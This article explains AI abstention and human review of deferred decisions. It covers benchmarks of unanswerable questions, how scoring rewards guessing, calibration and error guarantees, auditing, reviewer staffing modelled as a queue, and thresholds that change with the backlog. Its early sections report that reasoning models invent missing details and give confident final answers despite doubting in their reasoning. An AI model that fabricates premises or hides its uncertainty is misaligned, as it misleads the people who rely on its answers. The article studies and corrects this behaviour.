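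The benchmark combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others depend on opinion, on recent events, or on details the user left out. For several mathematics and science sets, the researchers made ordinary problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They also included answerable questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention. It was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had also labelled, so small differences between models' scores are unreliable.

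When 20 models were given unanswerable questions, the share on which they abstained ranged from nearly all in a set of famous unknowns to almost none in a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model abstaining about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one.

Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models their developers had built them from. It fell even on mathematics, which the reasoning training had covered. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, the reasoning models often invented one and used it to solve the problem. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

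The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning text, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem can be solved, but the models still fail to abstain. If so, a probe or a reader of the reasoning text could recover some of the doubt missing from the final answer. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning text as abstentions, they also got more false alarms. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention worked better, raising abstention without many more false alarms, and any organisation could easily try it.

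These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the agent tests by Liu and colleagues showed that newer ones still have trouble. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, because a model sometimes answers a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

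Tests have also become better at separating good judgement from general caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models the same multiple-choice question in two forms, one with the right answer among the options and one without. A model should abstain only on the second form, and one that abstains equally often on both is just being cautious.

### Why models learn to guess

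Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame much of this behaviour on how developers score their models. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring if it guesses and no chance if it abstains, so guessing gives it a higher expected score. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

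OpenAI's post gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The o4-mini model is two percentage points more accurate but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a correct answer's credit for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

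Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty as part of each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

L ÷ (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 gives 75%. To match the office's threshold of 93%, the penalty would have to be about 13. No single penalty suits every use, so a model should be able to adjust to the one given in the question.

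The scoring argument may also explain why a chat model's token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text, and this stage tends to produce good calibration. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, says in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training destroys that calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

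The comparison of two OpenAI models doesn't prove that scoring caused the difference, since the models differ in many other ways. Training experiments give more direct evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can verify. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the reward and found that moderate credit for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the stated penalty during training, with a sentence in each prompt giving the credit for abstaining, from 0.2 to 0.8 of the credit for a right answer.

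Scoring is only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model will make errors on facts that appear only once in its training text, even if that text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about a fifth of all the birthdays after pretraining. Better scoring would encourage it to abstain on the birthdays that appear once, but the model would still need a way to identify them.

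### Correcting the scores with labelled cases

An organisation that can't retrain a model can still correct its confidence scores. It needs a sample of cases with known answers that weren't used in training. It groups these cases by the model's stated confidence, counts how often the model was right in each group, and uses the results to fit a correction. It then checks the corrected scores on a separate set of cases.

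A common correction for class probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities best fit the labelled cases. With the office's two-way choice, a temperature of 1.3 turns 0.93 into 0.88 and 0.99 into 0.97. It also turns 0.967 into 0.93, so the office can get the same result by applying its usual threshold of 0.93 to the corrected probabilities or a threshold of 0.967 to the uncorrected probabilities.

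Temperature scaling adjusts every score with a single parameter, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.70. Isotonic regression can, because it fits a step function that may rise by any amount at each step, but it needs more labelled cases to avoid fitting noise. If the raw scores rank a wrong decision above a right one, neither method will reverse that order.

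The number of labelled cases near the threshold matters most. If the model is right on 88 of 100 such applications, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the office can't tell 0.88 from 0.93. With 400 applications, the margin shrinks to about three points, which is enough to tell them apart. Shaikh derives a similar rule for an agent that decides partway through an answer whether to hand over to a stronger model. His upper limit on the avoidable cost is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. He assumes in the proof that successive signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic. In a first test on two coding models, two of his three predictions held.

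An average across tasks can also hide the errors in each one. GPT-5-mini's errors on loans and toxic comments nearly cancelled out, so a single correction for both would have fixed neither. The office should check each type of application separately, and correct each separately where it has enough labelled cases.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Some organisations need to limit the error rate among released decisions, for example to 2%, but don't need an exact probability for each case. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to set a threshold for this. The method works with badly calibrated scores because it uses them only to rank cases.

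The organisation first collects labelled cases. For each candidate threshold, it counts the cases the system would have decided and the errors among them. The observed error rate may be low by luck, so the organisation calculates an upper bound that allows for chance. It then picks the threshold that lets the system decide the most cases while keeping the bound within the error limit. If no threshold passes, the method reports that it can't meet the limit with this model, score and sample.

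Dong and Shinnou try two bounds. With n decided cases and an accepted chance γ that the bound is too low, the simpler one is

errors ÷ n + √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2n)

If an office finds three errors in 300 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 8.1% on the true error rate, at 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate at which three or fewer errors would still turn up 5% of the time, is 2.6%. The office could therefore promise an error rate of at most 3% on this evidence, but not 2%. Six errors in 600 cases would bring the Clopper-Pearson bound just under 2%, although the observed rate would still be 1%.

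Testing more candidate thresholds raises the chance that one will pass by luck. To account for this, the proof requires dividing the accepted chance of failure by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate, given three errors in 300, rises to about 3.6%.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on two sets of general-knowledge questions with seven fairly small and old open models, using semantic entropy over ten answers. When the smallest Qwen model answered every question in one set, it got 16.3% wrong. With a 10% limit on the error rate and the Clopper-Pearson bound, it answered 51.7% of the questions and got 8.6% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, the method found no threshold in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and in the rest the model answered only 23.8% of the questions. A strict limit can therefore send most of the work to people.

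Dong and Shinnou skipped the division by the number of candidates in their experiments, which they justify by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. Skipping it normally requires stopping at the first failure, but their published algorithm keeps testing. The results are encouraging, but the proof doesn't strictly cover them. In one of the hardest settings, the method found a threshold in 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%, above the 5% limit.

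Even if an organisation follows the proof exactly, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over all released cases. The overall rate can stay within a 2% limit while the rate for a small group of applicants is 10%. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which here means that future cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones and the model stays the same.

Suppose 90% of the office's released applications come from employees, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% come from self-employed people, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%. If a new loan product raises the self-employed share to 30%, the rate doubles to 2%, although the model is no worse on either group. The office now exceeds a 1.5% limit that it met last month, but its calculations don't show the increase because they use last month's labels.

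The assumption can also fail over time. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) test models on financial facts sorted by the month each became public, from January 2023 to September 2026. They look for the month when a model's accuracy finishes falling to a lower level, and this month differs between models. A threshold set with questions from before the drop isn't guaranteed to work for questions from after it, even if the two sets look alike.

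### Auditing the decisions nobody reviewed

The office can't detect such a change from its queue, because no one checks the 9,400 applications released each day. Appeals may reveal some wrongful refusals, but applicants who were wrongly approved have little reason to complain. The office therefore also needs reviewers to decide a random sample of the released applications.

Suppose it draws 60 released applications a day for five days. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes five reviewer-hours a day, on top of the 50 for the queue. If the reviewers find three errors in the 300 applications, the estimated selective risk is 1%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. At 9,400 releases a day, that is about 20 to 270 wrong decisions a day.

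A weekly audit of 300 applications can reveal a very large rise in errors but not a modest one. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the office would expect to find six errors in a week's audit. That gives an interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, which still includes the old rate. After four weeks, 24 errors in 1,200 would give an interval of about 1.3% to 3.0%, which excludes the old rate, but by then the office would have released about 190,000 applications.

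Mistakes by the auditors can greatly inflate the estimated error rate. The office's reviewers are wrong on 3% of the cases they get from the queue. If they were wrong as often on the audited files, they would mark about nine of the 297 correct decisions as errors, three times the number of real ones, and the estimate would be near 4% instead of 1%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent error before the office counts it. The first reviewer should also decide without seeing the model's answer, since someone who merely confirms it will miss errors.

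The office can sample more heavily near the threshold, where it most needs to know whether decisions with a confidence of 0.93 are right 93% of the time. Most released applications may have very high confidence, in which case a simple random sample would contain few near the threshold. The office can instead draw half its sample from released applications between 0.93 and 0.97 and half from the rest, then weight each half by its share of releases when it calculates the overall rate. It has to select randomly within each half, and it can't leave either half out, because the system may be wrong about a novel application even when its confidence is 0.99.

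Auditing 60 applications a day costs $240 in wages. At an error rate of 1%, those applications contain 0.6 errors on average, worth $60, so catching them doesn't cover the cost of the audit. The office is paying for labels on high-confidence cases, which it needs to recalibrate the model or renew a guarantee and can't get from the queue.

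## How many reviewers the queue needs

The office's 600 deferred applications take 50 hours to review, which is exactly a ten-hour day's work for five people. Five reviewers would still fall behind because the applications arrive irregularly. Sometimes four come at once, and at other times a reviewer has nothing to do. A team with no spare capacity can't make up that idle time. The office therefore needs at least six reviewers, and whether it needs more depends on how long it is willing to let applications wait.

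### The waiting-line model

The standard way to answer this is to model the queue as a single line with several people working through it. Cases arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The next free reviewer takes the case at the front of the line. Review times vary at random too, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The model needs three numbers:

- λ (lambda), the average number of cases that arrive in an hour
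- μ (mu), the average number of cases one busy reviewer clears in an hour
- c, the number of reviewers

All the reviewers together can clear cμ cases an hour, so utilisation is λ ÷ cμ.

In 1917 Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen telephone company, published a formula for the chance C that a new arrival finds everyone busy and has to wait. Let a be λ ÷ μ, the number of reviewers the work would occupy if it arrived perfectly evenly. Then:

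S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

T = a^c ÷ (c! × (1 − utilisation))

C = T ÷ (S + T)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. S adds up the relative likelihoods of every situation in which at least one reviewer is free, and T does the same for every situation in which all of them are busy. Two more formulas follow from C:

mean wait = C ÷ (cμ − λ)

chance of waiting longer than t = C × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

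Here cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity in cases per hour, e is about 2.718, and t is in hours because the rates are hourly.

At the office, 60 deferred cases arrive an hour and each reviewer clears 12. With six reviewers, a is 5, S is 91.4 and T is 130.2, so 59% of cases wait. Spare capacity is 72 − 60, or 12 cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.59 ÷ 12 hours, or about 2.9 minutes. About 8% of cases wait longer than ten minutes.

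Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, applies the same model to AI agents that need a person's approval before they act. In his example, an agent that wants to place an order of €50,000 or more must wait for a manager's approval, and the system cancels the order if nobody answers within ten minutes. He considers such oversight ineffective if the mean wait exceeds the time available. Oversight can also fail when the mean wait is below the limit. With the office's six reviewers, the mean wait is under three minutes, but they would still start too late on 8% of the orders. A review takes five minutes on average, which leaves about five minutes for waiting, and 22% of cases wait longer than that.

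### From six reviewers to seven

Suppose the deferral rate rises from 6% to 7%, perhaps because the office raised its threshold slightly or a lender changed a form.

| Deferral rate | Cases an hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait | Waiting over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60 | 6 | 83% | 2.9 minutes | 8% |
| 7% | 70 | 6 | 97% | 28 minutes | 66% |
| 7.2% | 72 | 6 | 100% | never settles | never settles |
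| 7% | 70 | 7 | 83% | 2.4 minutes | 5% |
| 6% | 60 | 7 | 71% | 0.8 minutes | under 1% |

When the work grows by a sixth, the mean wait grows more than ninefold, mostly because spare capacity falls from 12 cases an hour to 2. At 7.2% no spare capacity is left, and the backlog tends to grow while the office is open. At 8% it grows by about eight cases an hour.

These are long-run averages. At 6% the queue settles within hours, but at 7% the backlog builds so slowly that a queue that starts empty each morning wouldn't reach a 28-minute average in one day. It would reach that average over several days if the office carried unfinished cases over to the next morning.

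A seventh reviewer brings the mean wait at 7% back to about 2.4 minutes. Cutting the number of cases would do the same, for example by checking for missing payslips before an applicant can submit the form. Besanson argues that a saturated system gains more from halving the cases its agents send to people than from adding staff, but either would be enough at the office. More broadly, he argues that whoever chooses the rule for sending cases to people should also choose the staff to handle them. If one manager sets the office's threshold and another sets the rota, a change that looks tiny to the first can overwhelm the second's team.

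### The price of short waits

Seven reviewers at $48 an hour cost $3,360 for a ten-hour day, or $5.60 for each of the 600 applications. Five minutes of work on each application would cost only $4. The extra $960 a day pays for 20 hours in which reviewers have no case to review. It raises the day's total from $13,600 to $14,560, so routing now saves $6,840 a day compared with full automation.

Keeping waits short requires some idle time, and the office has to decide how short the waits need to be. On an ordinary day, with deferrals at 6%, the seventh reviewer costs $480 and saves applicants a total of about 21 hours of waiting, or about $23 an hour. If deferrals stay at 7%, the same $480 saves nearly 300 hours, at under $2 an hour. The seventh reviewer is therefore mainly insurance against busier days. An office that posts its decisions the next morning may not need a seventh reviewer, but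 one with customers waiting on the phone probably does.

The extra cost also lowers the threshold. With reviews at $5.60, the formula gives 1 − 0.03 − 0.056, or about 0.91 instead of 0.93. Deferring an application at 92% confidence used to cost $7 and now costs $8.60, while releasing it still costs $8 in expected errors.

This lower threshold is right only if staff numbers follow volume. Once seven reviewers are on shift, their wages stay the same however many cases they review, unless the office can send someone home. On a quiet afternoon, even an application at 95% confidence is worth reviewing, because releasing it has an expected cost of $5 and a reviewer's errors cost only $3. That is one reason to move the threshold with the backlog. The day's audit files can wait, so reviewers can also work on them in quiet periods.

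Larger teams need proportionally less idle time. An office with ten times as many deferred cases could handle them with 52 reviewers and a mean wait of under two minutes. Ten separate offices of six would need 60 reviewers and still have longer waits. The larger office would pay about $4.16 a case, so its best threshold would be almost back at 0.93.

Splitting a team lengthens the wait. If the office divides its six reviewers into two groups of three, each with its own kind of application and half the cases, the mean wait rises from 2.9 minutes to 7. To bring it back down, the specialists would have to work about 14% faster than they did on mixed files. Specialising may still be worthwhile if it makes them more accurate.

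### What the formulas leave out

**Peaks.** The model assumes a steady arrival rate, but applications tend to come in at certain hours. Suppose half the day's 600 deferred cases arrive in the first three hours. Reviewers can handle 72 cases an hour but receive 100, so about 84 are waiting at the end of that period. A case that arrives then waits about 70 minutes, although utilisation for the whole day is still 83%. Nine reviewers for the first three hours and four for the other seven could keep up with arrivals, using 55 paid hours instead of 60. Arrivals can also cluster because one unfamiliar document can make the system defer every application that includes it.

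**Breaks and absences.** When one of the six reviewers goes to lunch, the other five can clear 60 cases an hour, which is exactly the arrival rate. The formulas count only people who are working on files. If breaks, training and leave take up a fifth of paid time, the office needs seven or eight employees to keep six at work, and the cost per case rises again.

The model assumes that about 5% of reviews take more than 15 minutes, but real review times may vary more. A common approximation accounts for this by multiplying the mean wait by (1 + v²) ÷ 2, where v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. In the basic model, v is 1. If a few very long files raise v to 2 while the average review still takes five minutes, the mean wait at 6% rises from 2.9 minutes to about 7.3.

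Reviewing urgent cases first changes who waits but doesn't add capacity. If a tenth of the cases are urgent and 6% of decisions are deferred, urgent cases wait about half a minute on average, and the others wait 3.2 minutes instead of 2.9. At 7% deferral, urgent cases still wait less than a minute, but the others wait about 31 minutes. A manager who watches only the urgent cases could easily miss that the queue is close to overflowing.

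**Reopened cases.** Some applicants will send another document or dispute the decision. If each review has a one-in-ten chance of leading to another, arrivals rise from 60 an hour to about 67, and the mean wait with six reviewers triples to nine minutes. The office would miss this increase if it counted applications instead of reviews.

Managers can capture most of these effects together by simulating the queue from a few weeks of logged arrival and review times. The formulas are still useful for a first estimate and for seeing how close a team is to its limit.

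### The postal encoding centres

The US Postal Service has run a much larger queue of this kind for three decades. When its sorting machines can't read an address, a slower computer tries to read an image of it, much like the stronger model in a cascade. If that also fails, an operator at a remote encoding centre looks at the image and types enough of the address for the machine to print a barcode. The service expected the slower computer to cut the typing by about 25%, according to *Postal Service* (1995), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

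GAO estimated the Postal Service's staffing needs the same way the office arrived at five reviewers. The service expected the equivalent of 23 billion images a year, and operators handled about 750 an hour, so it would need 17,000 operators. GAO called this a minimum because it counted only hours at the keyboard. The service had begun the work in 1991, intending to phase it out as machines improved, but by 1995 it planned up to 75 centres with no end date. A second GAO report, *Postal Employment and Barcoding* (1995), counted 14,571 temporary employees at the centres that November, up from none in April 1993, not including permanent and contract staff.

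Keying time was also a poor guide to cost. In the centres that the Postal Service ran itself, GAO found a direct cost of 2.8 cents an image. Temporary staff did most of the work for $9.74 an hour, and at the average speed of 729 images an hour, their wages came to only about 1.3 cents an image. GAO listed idle time among the complications, because the service kept paying operators when the mail plants sent too little work to keep them busy.

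The forecast of 23 billion images was too high. At the peak in 1997, 55 centres processed 19 billion, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013). When the service set up the centres, its machines could read only 2% of handwritten addresses, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009). By 2013 they could read nearly 98%.

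The Postal Service soon closed more centres than it had planned. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (July 1999) reported that better readers would let the service close nine. By the end of 2001 it had closed 30, which USPS's *Remote Encoding Centers* (2001) attributes to better recognition. It closed five more in 2002, according to a later USPS page with the same title. The last centre, in Salt Lake City, had more than 1,600 employees in 2015, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), and just over 730 by 2024, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

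| Date | Centres | Images | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion a year | no total found in these sources |
| End of 2001 | 25 | | |
| End of 2002 | 20 | | |
| April 2009 | 5 | | 727 at Glendale alone |
| February 2013 | 2 | 2.4 billion a year | 797 at Wichita alone |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion a year | over 1,600 |
| April 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million a day, or about 0.8 billion a year | over 730 |

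Besides better machine reading, USPS points to a large drop in handwritten letters as a cause of the decline. The decline would have been steeper if the service hadn't moved large envelopes, parcels and change-of-address mail into the remaining centres. Even so, small gains in machine reading can greatly reduce the work in a queue like this. A machine that goes from reading 96% of addresses to 98% sends people half as many images.

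Temporary staff carried much of the risk. The service had agreed with the postal workers' union that temporary employees would work 70% of the hours and permanent ones 30%. When it announced the closure of the Wichita centre in 2013, it promised the 417 permanent employees other postal jobs and offered the 380 others help finding work elsewhere. Wichita stayed open into 2014, and APWU's *Clerk Craft Negotiates New Customer Care Center* (2014) describes an agreement for 251 customer-service posts on the same site. An office that expects its model to improve faces the same choice on a smaller scale, between permanent reviewers, who may run out of work, and temporary ones, who take what they have learned with them when they leave.

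Over time, the centres also pooled their work. In the early years in Salt Lake City, each terminal handled mail for one city, and operators had to change seats when another city fell behind. Later, any operator could take an image from anywhere in the country. Pooling removes the waste of separate queues, but the centre's manager told The Salt Lake Tribune that the site had become "a single point of failure". Pooling also didn't remove the seasonal peak, and many operators worked 12-hour days, six days a week, for almost a month before Christmas.

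### When only the harder cases are left

As a model improves, it usually takes over the easiest of the deferred cases first, so the average review gets longer. Suppose half of the office's 600 deferred applications take three minutes each and half take seven. A better model then handles 200 of the three-minute ones. The queue shrinks by a third, but the work falls by only a fifth, from 50 hours to 40, because the average review now takes six minutes. Cutting the team by a third would leave it short of staff.

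Longer reviews can overload the queue just as higher volume can. If the average review rises from five minutes to six, each reviewer clears ten cases an hour. Six reviewers can then clear 60 an hour, which is the number that arrive at 6% deferral, so the queue never stabilizes. With a seventh reviewer, the mean wait is about 3.7 minutes.

The postal figures offer a rough check on whether reviews get longer. In 1994 and 1995, postal operators averaged 729 images an hour, or about five seconds each. In 2015, each operator handled roughly 6,500 a day, which would be about 810 an hour over an eight-hour shift. There is no sign of a slowdown, even though machines had by then taken over nearly all the readable handwriting. Output per employee changed little afterwards, from about 1.25 million images a year in 2015 to 1.15 million in 2024, and a different share of part-time staff could explain the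 gap.

The comparison is weak because the mix of mail, shift lengths and software all changed. The software may explain much of the result. USPS says operators often saw the image alongside whatever the computer had read, so they needed only a few keystrokes to finish the address. Operators may have spent more time reading the harder images but less time typing.

Typing an address is also much simpler than judging a loan application, where a hard case may mean reading more documents or calling an employer. Showing reviewers which entry caused the doubt could save them some time, but the office shouldn't assume that this will offset the harder mix of cases. It can measure the effect by logging how long each review takes, along with the model's confidence and the application type. Before a new model goes live, the office can then average the past review times for the cases the new model would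 still defer, and use that figure in the waiting formulas instead of the old five minutes.

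## What to do when the queue fills faster than people can clear it

When the deferral rate reaches 8%, the office's six reviewers receive 80 applications an hour and clear 72. The office can rarely bring in a seventh reviewer the same morning, so it can either let the queue grow or temporarily lower its confidence threshold and release some decisions that a person would normally check. The choice depends on how much delay each further deferral causes, which rises with the backlog.

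### The delay behind each deferral

Suppose deferrals are at the usual 6%, all six reviewers are busy and 11 applications are waiting when the office defers one more. Together the reviewers finish a case every 50 seconds, so the new application waits about ten minutes. Applications that arrive after it also wait longer, until the queue next clears. In the waiting-line model, the extra deferral adds about 70 minutes of waiting in total, including an hour for other applicants.

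A longer queue takes longer to clear, so more of the later applications inherit the delay. To weigh this against errors, the office has to put a price on waiting. The rule for deferring then becomes

(1 − p) × error cost > review cost + q × error cost + delay cost

p < 1 − q − (review cost + delay cost) ÷ error cost

where p is again the model's chance of being right and q the reviewer's chance of being wrong. The delay cost covers the applicant's own wait and everyone else's. At an invented price of $6 for an hour of waiting, the office gets these thresholds:

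| Applications already waiting | Wait for the new one | Waiting added in total | Delay cost | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all reviewers free | none | 3 minutes | $0.29 | 0.93 |
| None, all reviewers busy | 50 seconds | 15 minutes | $1.53 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 10 minutes | 70 minutes | $7.03 | 0.86 |
| 29 | 25 minutes | 160 minutes | $16.03 | 0.77 |
| 59 | 50 minutes | 310 minutes | $31.03 | 0.62 |

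For an application at 80% confidence, releasing the model's decision has an expected cost of $20. When 11 applications are waiting, a review costs about $14, including the cost of delay, so the office should send the application to a reviewer. When 29 are waiting, a review costs about $23, so the office should release the model's decision.

The table overstates how fast the threshold should fall, because it is based on the office continuing to defer 60 applications an hour. Once the threshold drops, fewer applications join the queue, so each one delays fewer others. The cost assigned to waiting affects the threshold even more. At $1 an hour instead of $6, the threshold with 59 applications waiting would be 0.88. If the six reviewers are on a fixed shift, the office pays the $4 of wages either way, which raises every threshold in the table by 0.04.

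Three recent papers derive rules of this kind, though they don't all describe them as confidence thresholds. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) give each task a risk score and send the task to a person if its score reaches a threshold that rises with the backlog. If the score is the chance of an error, a risk of 0.2 is a confidence of 0.8, so raising the risk threshold is the same as lowering the confidence threshold. They call the delay cost the "shadow price of capacity", which is the increase in total expected future costs when the queue gets one case longer.

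Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, defer a question when the model's accuracy at its level of confidence is below

1 − (marginal cost of deferral ÷ error cost)

Sending another case to a person adds the review fee and an expected rise in future costs. This added cost grows with the queue, so the confidence threshold below which cases go to people falls. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, compare the loss that a review would avoid with the number of similar posts already waiting. The more posts are waiting, the larger that loss must be for a new post to be sent to review. If wrongly keeping a post is as harmful as wrongly removing one, this rule also amounts to a confidence threshold that falls as the queue grows.

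Wang and Rachev's proof isn't rigorous at an important step. They need to show that each additional case in the queue costs at least as much as the one before. Their argument relies partly on the best policy taking the lower of two convex cost curves, but the lower of two convex curves need not be convex. The conclusion doesn't depend on their paper alone, because Saketos and colleagues prove in their own model that the threshold falls as the backlog grows. All three papers assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so none includes the office's term for reviewer error.

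### Choosing which posts people see

Social platforms have the most posts to review relative to their number of reviewers. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly send a post to a person if its estimated harm lies between two fixed cut-offs. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed cut-offs don't account for the state of the queue or for how much posts with the same average harm can differ.

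Their algorithm, BACID, sorts posts into types that look alike to the model. A type might be short texts containing a certain word. The model knows how harmful each type is on average, but only a reviewer can find out how harmful a particular post is. When a post arrives, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It makes a provisional decision, removing the post if its type is harmful on average and keeping it up otherwise. This decision takes effect at once.
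2. It calculates what the provisional decision is likely to lose over the post's lifetime, the period in which people would still look at it. A harmful post left up causes a loss, and so does a harmless post taken down.
3. It multiplies that loss by a small constant and compares the result with the number of posts of the same type in the queue. If the result is at least as large, the post joins the queue.
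4. When choosing the next post for review, it multiplies the length of each type's queue by the speed at which reviewers clear that type. It picks the type with the highest product and takes the post of that type that has waited longest.
5. If the reviewer disagrees with the provisional decision, the algorithm reverses it.

The constant is 1 ÷ √(number of types × longest lifetime). One of the paper's simulations has two types, texts and videos. Texts have the longer lifetime, at 10,000 periods, so the constant is about 0.007. A text is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so either provisional decision loses an average of 0.5 a period, or 5,000 over the text's lifetime. Multiplying that by the constant gives about 35, so a new text joins the queue only if no more than 35 texts are already in it. A video lasts 1,000 periods and is harmful 95% of the time. Removing it loses an average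 of only 0.05 a period, or 50 over its lifetime. Multiplying that by the constant gives about 0.35, so a video joins only if no other video is in the queue.

The fourth step favours posts that are quick to review and stops the queue for one type of post from growing without limit while reviewers work on another.

A simple example in the paper shows that a platform does badly if it sends every post to people for review or sends none. In the example, all posts are of one type, one post arrives in each period, and people can review one every two periods on average. Let L be the loss from never reviewing a post.

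At best, people review half the posts immediately and the other half lose L each, for an average loss of L/2 a period. A policy that leaves everything to the AI loses L a period, which is L/2 more than the best case. A policy that sends everything to people makes the queue grow by about one post every two periods. The reviewers are always busy, but before long they reach most posts after the posts' lifetimes are over, too late for a review to help. Lykouris and Weng show that this policy loses at least L/6 more than the best case.

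Both excess losses grow in proportion to the lifetime of a post. BACID's excess loss grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so a hundredfold longer lifetime raises the limit on it only tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic policy can do better than square-root growth in every setting. These results leave out constants, so a platform can't use them to work out how long its posts must last before BACID is worth using.

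The simulations are more informative about that. In one, nine reviewers work for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000, and this cycle repeats until 500,000 periods have passed. BACID's excess loss stayed near zero for every lifetime tested, from 50 to 500 periods. The other policies did much worse, including one that adjusted its deferrals to the expected number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty, but not to the backlog. A manager with a good rota and forecast would still gain from watching the backlog.

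BACID works less well when there are many types of post, because it counts only waiting posts of the same type. If thousands of types have one or two posts each, that count understates the congestion. Lykouris and Weng therefore group types that take about the same time to review and count everything waiting in the group. The office could likewise count all its five-minute files together, whatever the kind of loan.

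### Learning while the queue is full

A backlog can also keep an algorithm from learning. Lykouris and Weng simulated a version of BACID that had to learn from completed reviews how harmful each type of content was. For types with uncertain estimates, it used the highest plausible value for the loss a review would avoid, which should have directed reviews to the types with the least data. But the text queue was always longer than the video queue, so reviewers never reached a video. Without video reviews, the algorithm estimated that videos were neither harmful nor harmless on average and left them all up, although 95% were harmful.

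Their remedy is a separate place in the queue for a post whose type the system can't yet classify. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. This uses little capacity, and in the simulation the algorithm soon learned that videos were harmful. The office's daily audit files need similar protection. They are the easiest work to postpone when the queue is long, but the queue may be long because the applications have changed in a way that only an audit would reveal.

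Saketos and colleagues, at KTH in Stockholm, studied the same problem for language models in a paper from October 2026. Their system runs each question through a model 20 times and uses the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. That gives 21 levels, including one for questions where the system can't extract an answer. How often the model is right at each level is unknown at the start, and the system can estimate it only from questions it defers, after an expert has reached them.

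Their algorithm, KL-PBD, deals with this by assuming that the model's accuracy at each confidence level is the lowest still plausible given the reviews so far. It then works out the best threshold for the current backlog and defers the question if the assumed accuracy is below that threshold. Before any reviews are in, the lowest plausible accuracy is zero, so the system defers freely unless the queue is too long.

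The lowest plausible accuracy, v, is the smallest value for which

n × [a × ln(a ÷ v) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − v))] ≤ ln T + ln(ln T)

Here n is the number of completed reviews at that level, a is the share in which the model was right, and T is the number of rounds the system will run, with at most one question in each. If T is 100,000, v is about 0.68 after 90 right answers in 100 reviews and about 0.84 after 900 in 1,000. The system therefore stops deferring decisions at a level only after enough reviews have confirmed the model's accuracy there.

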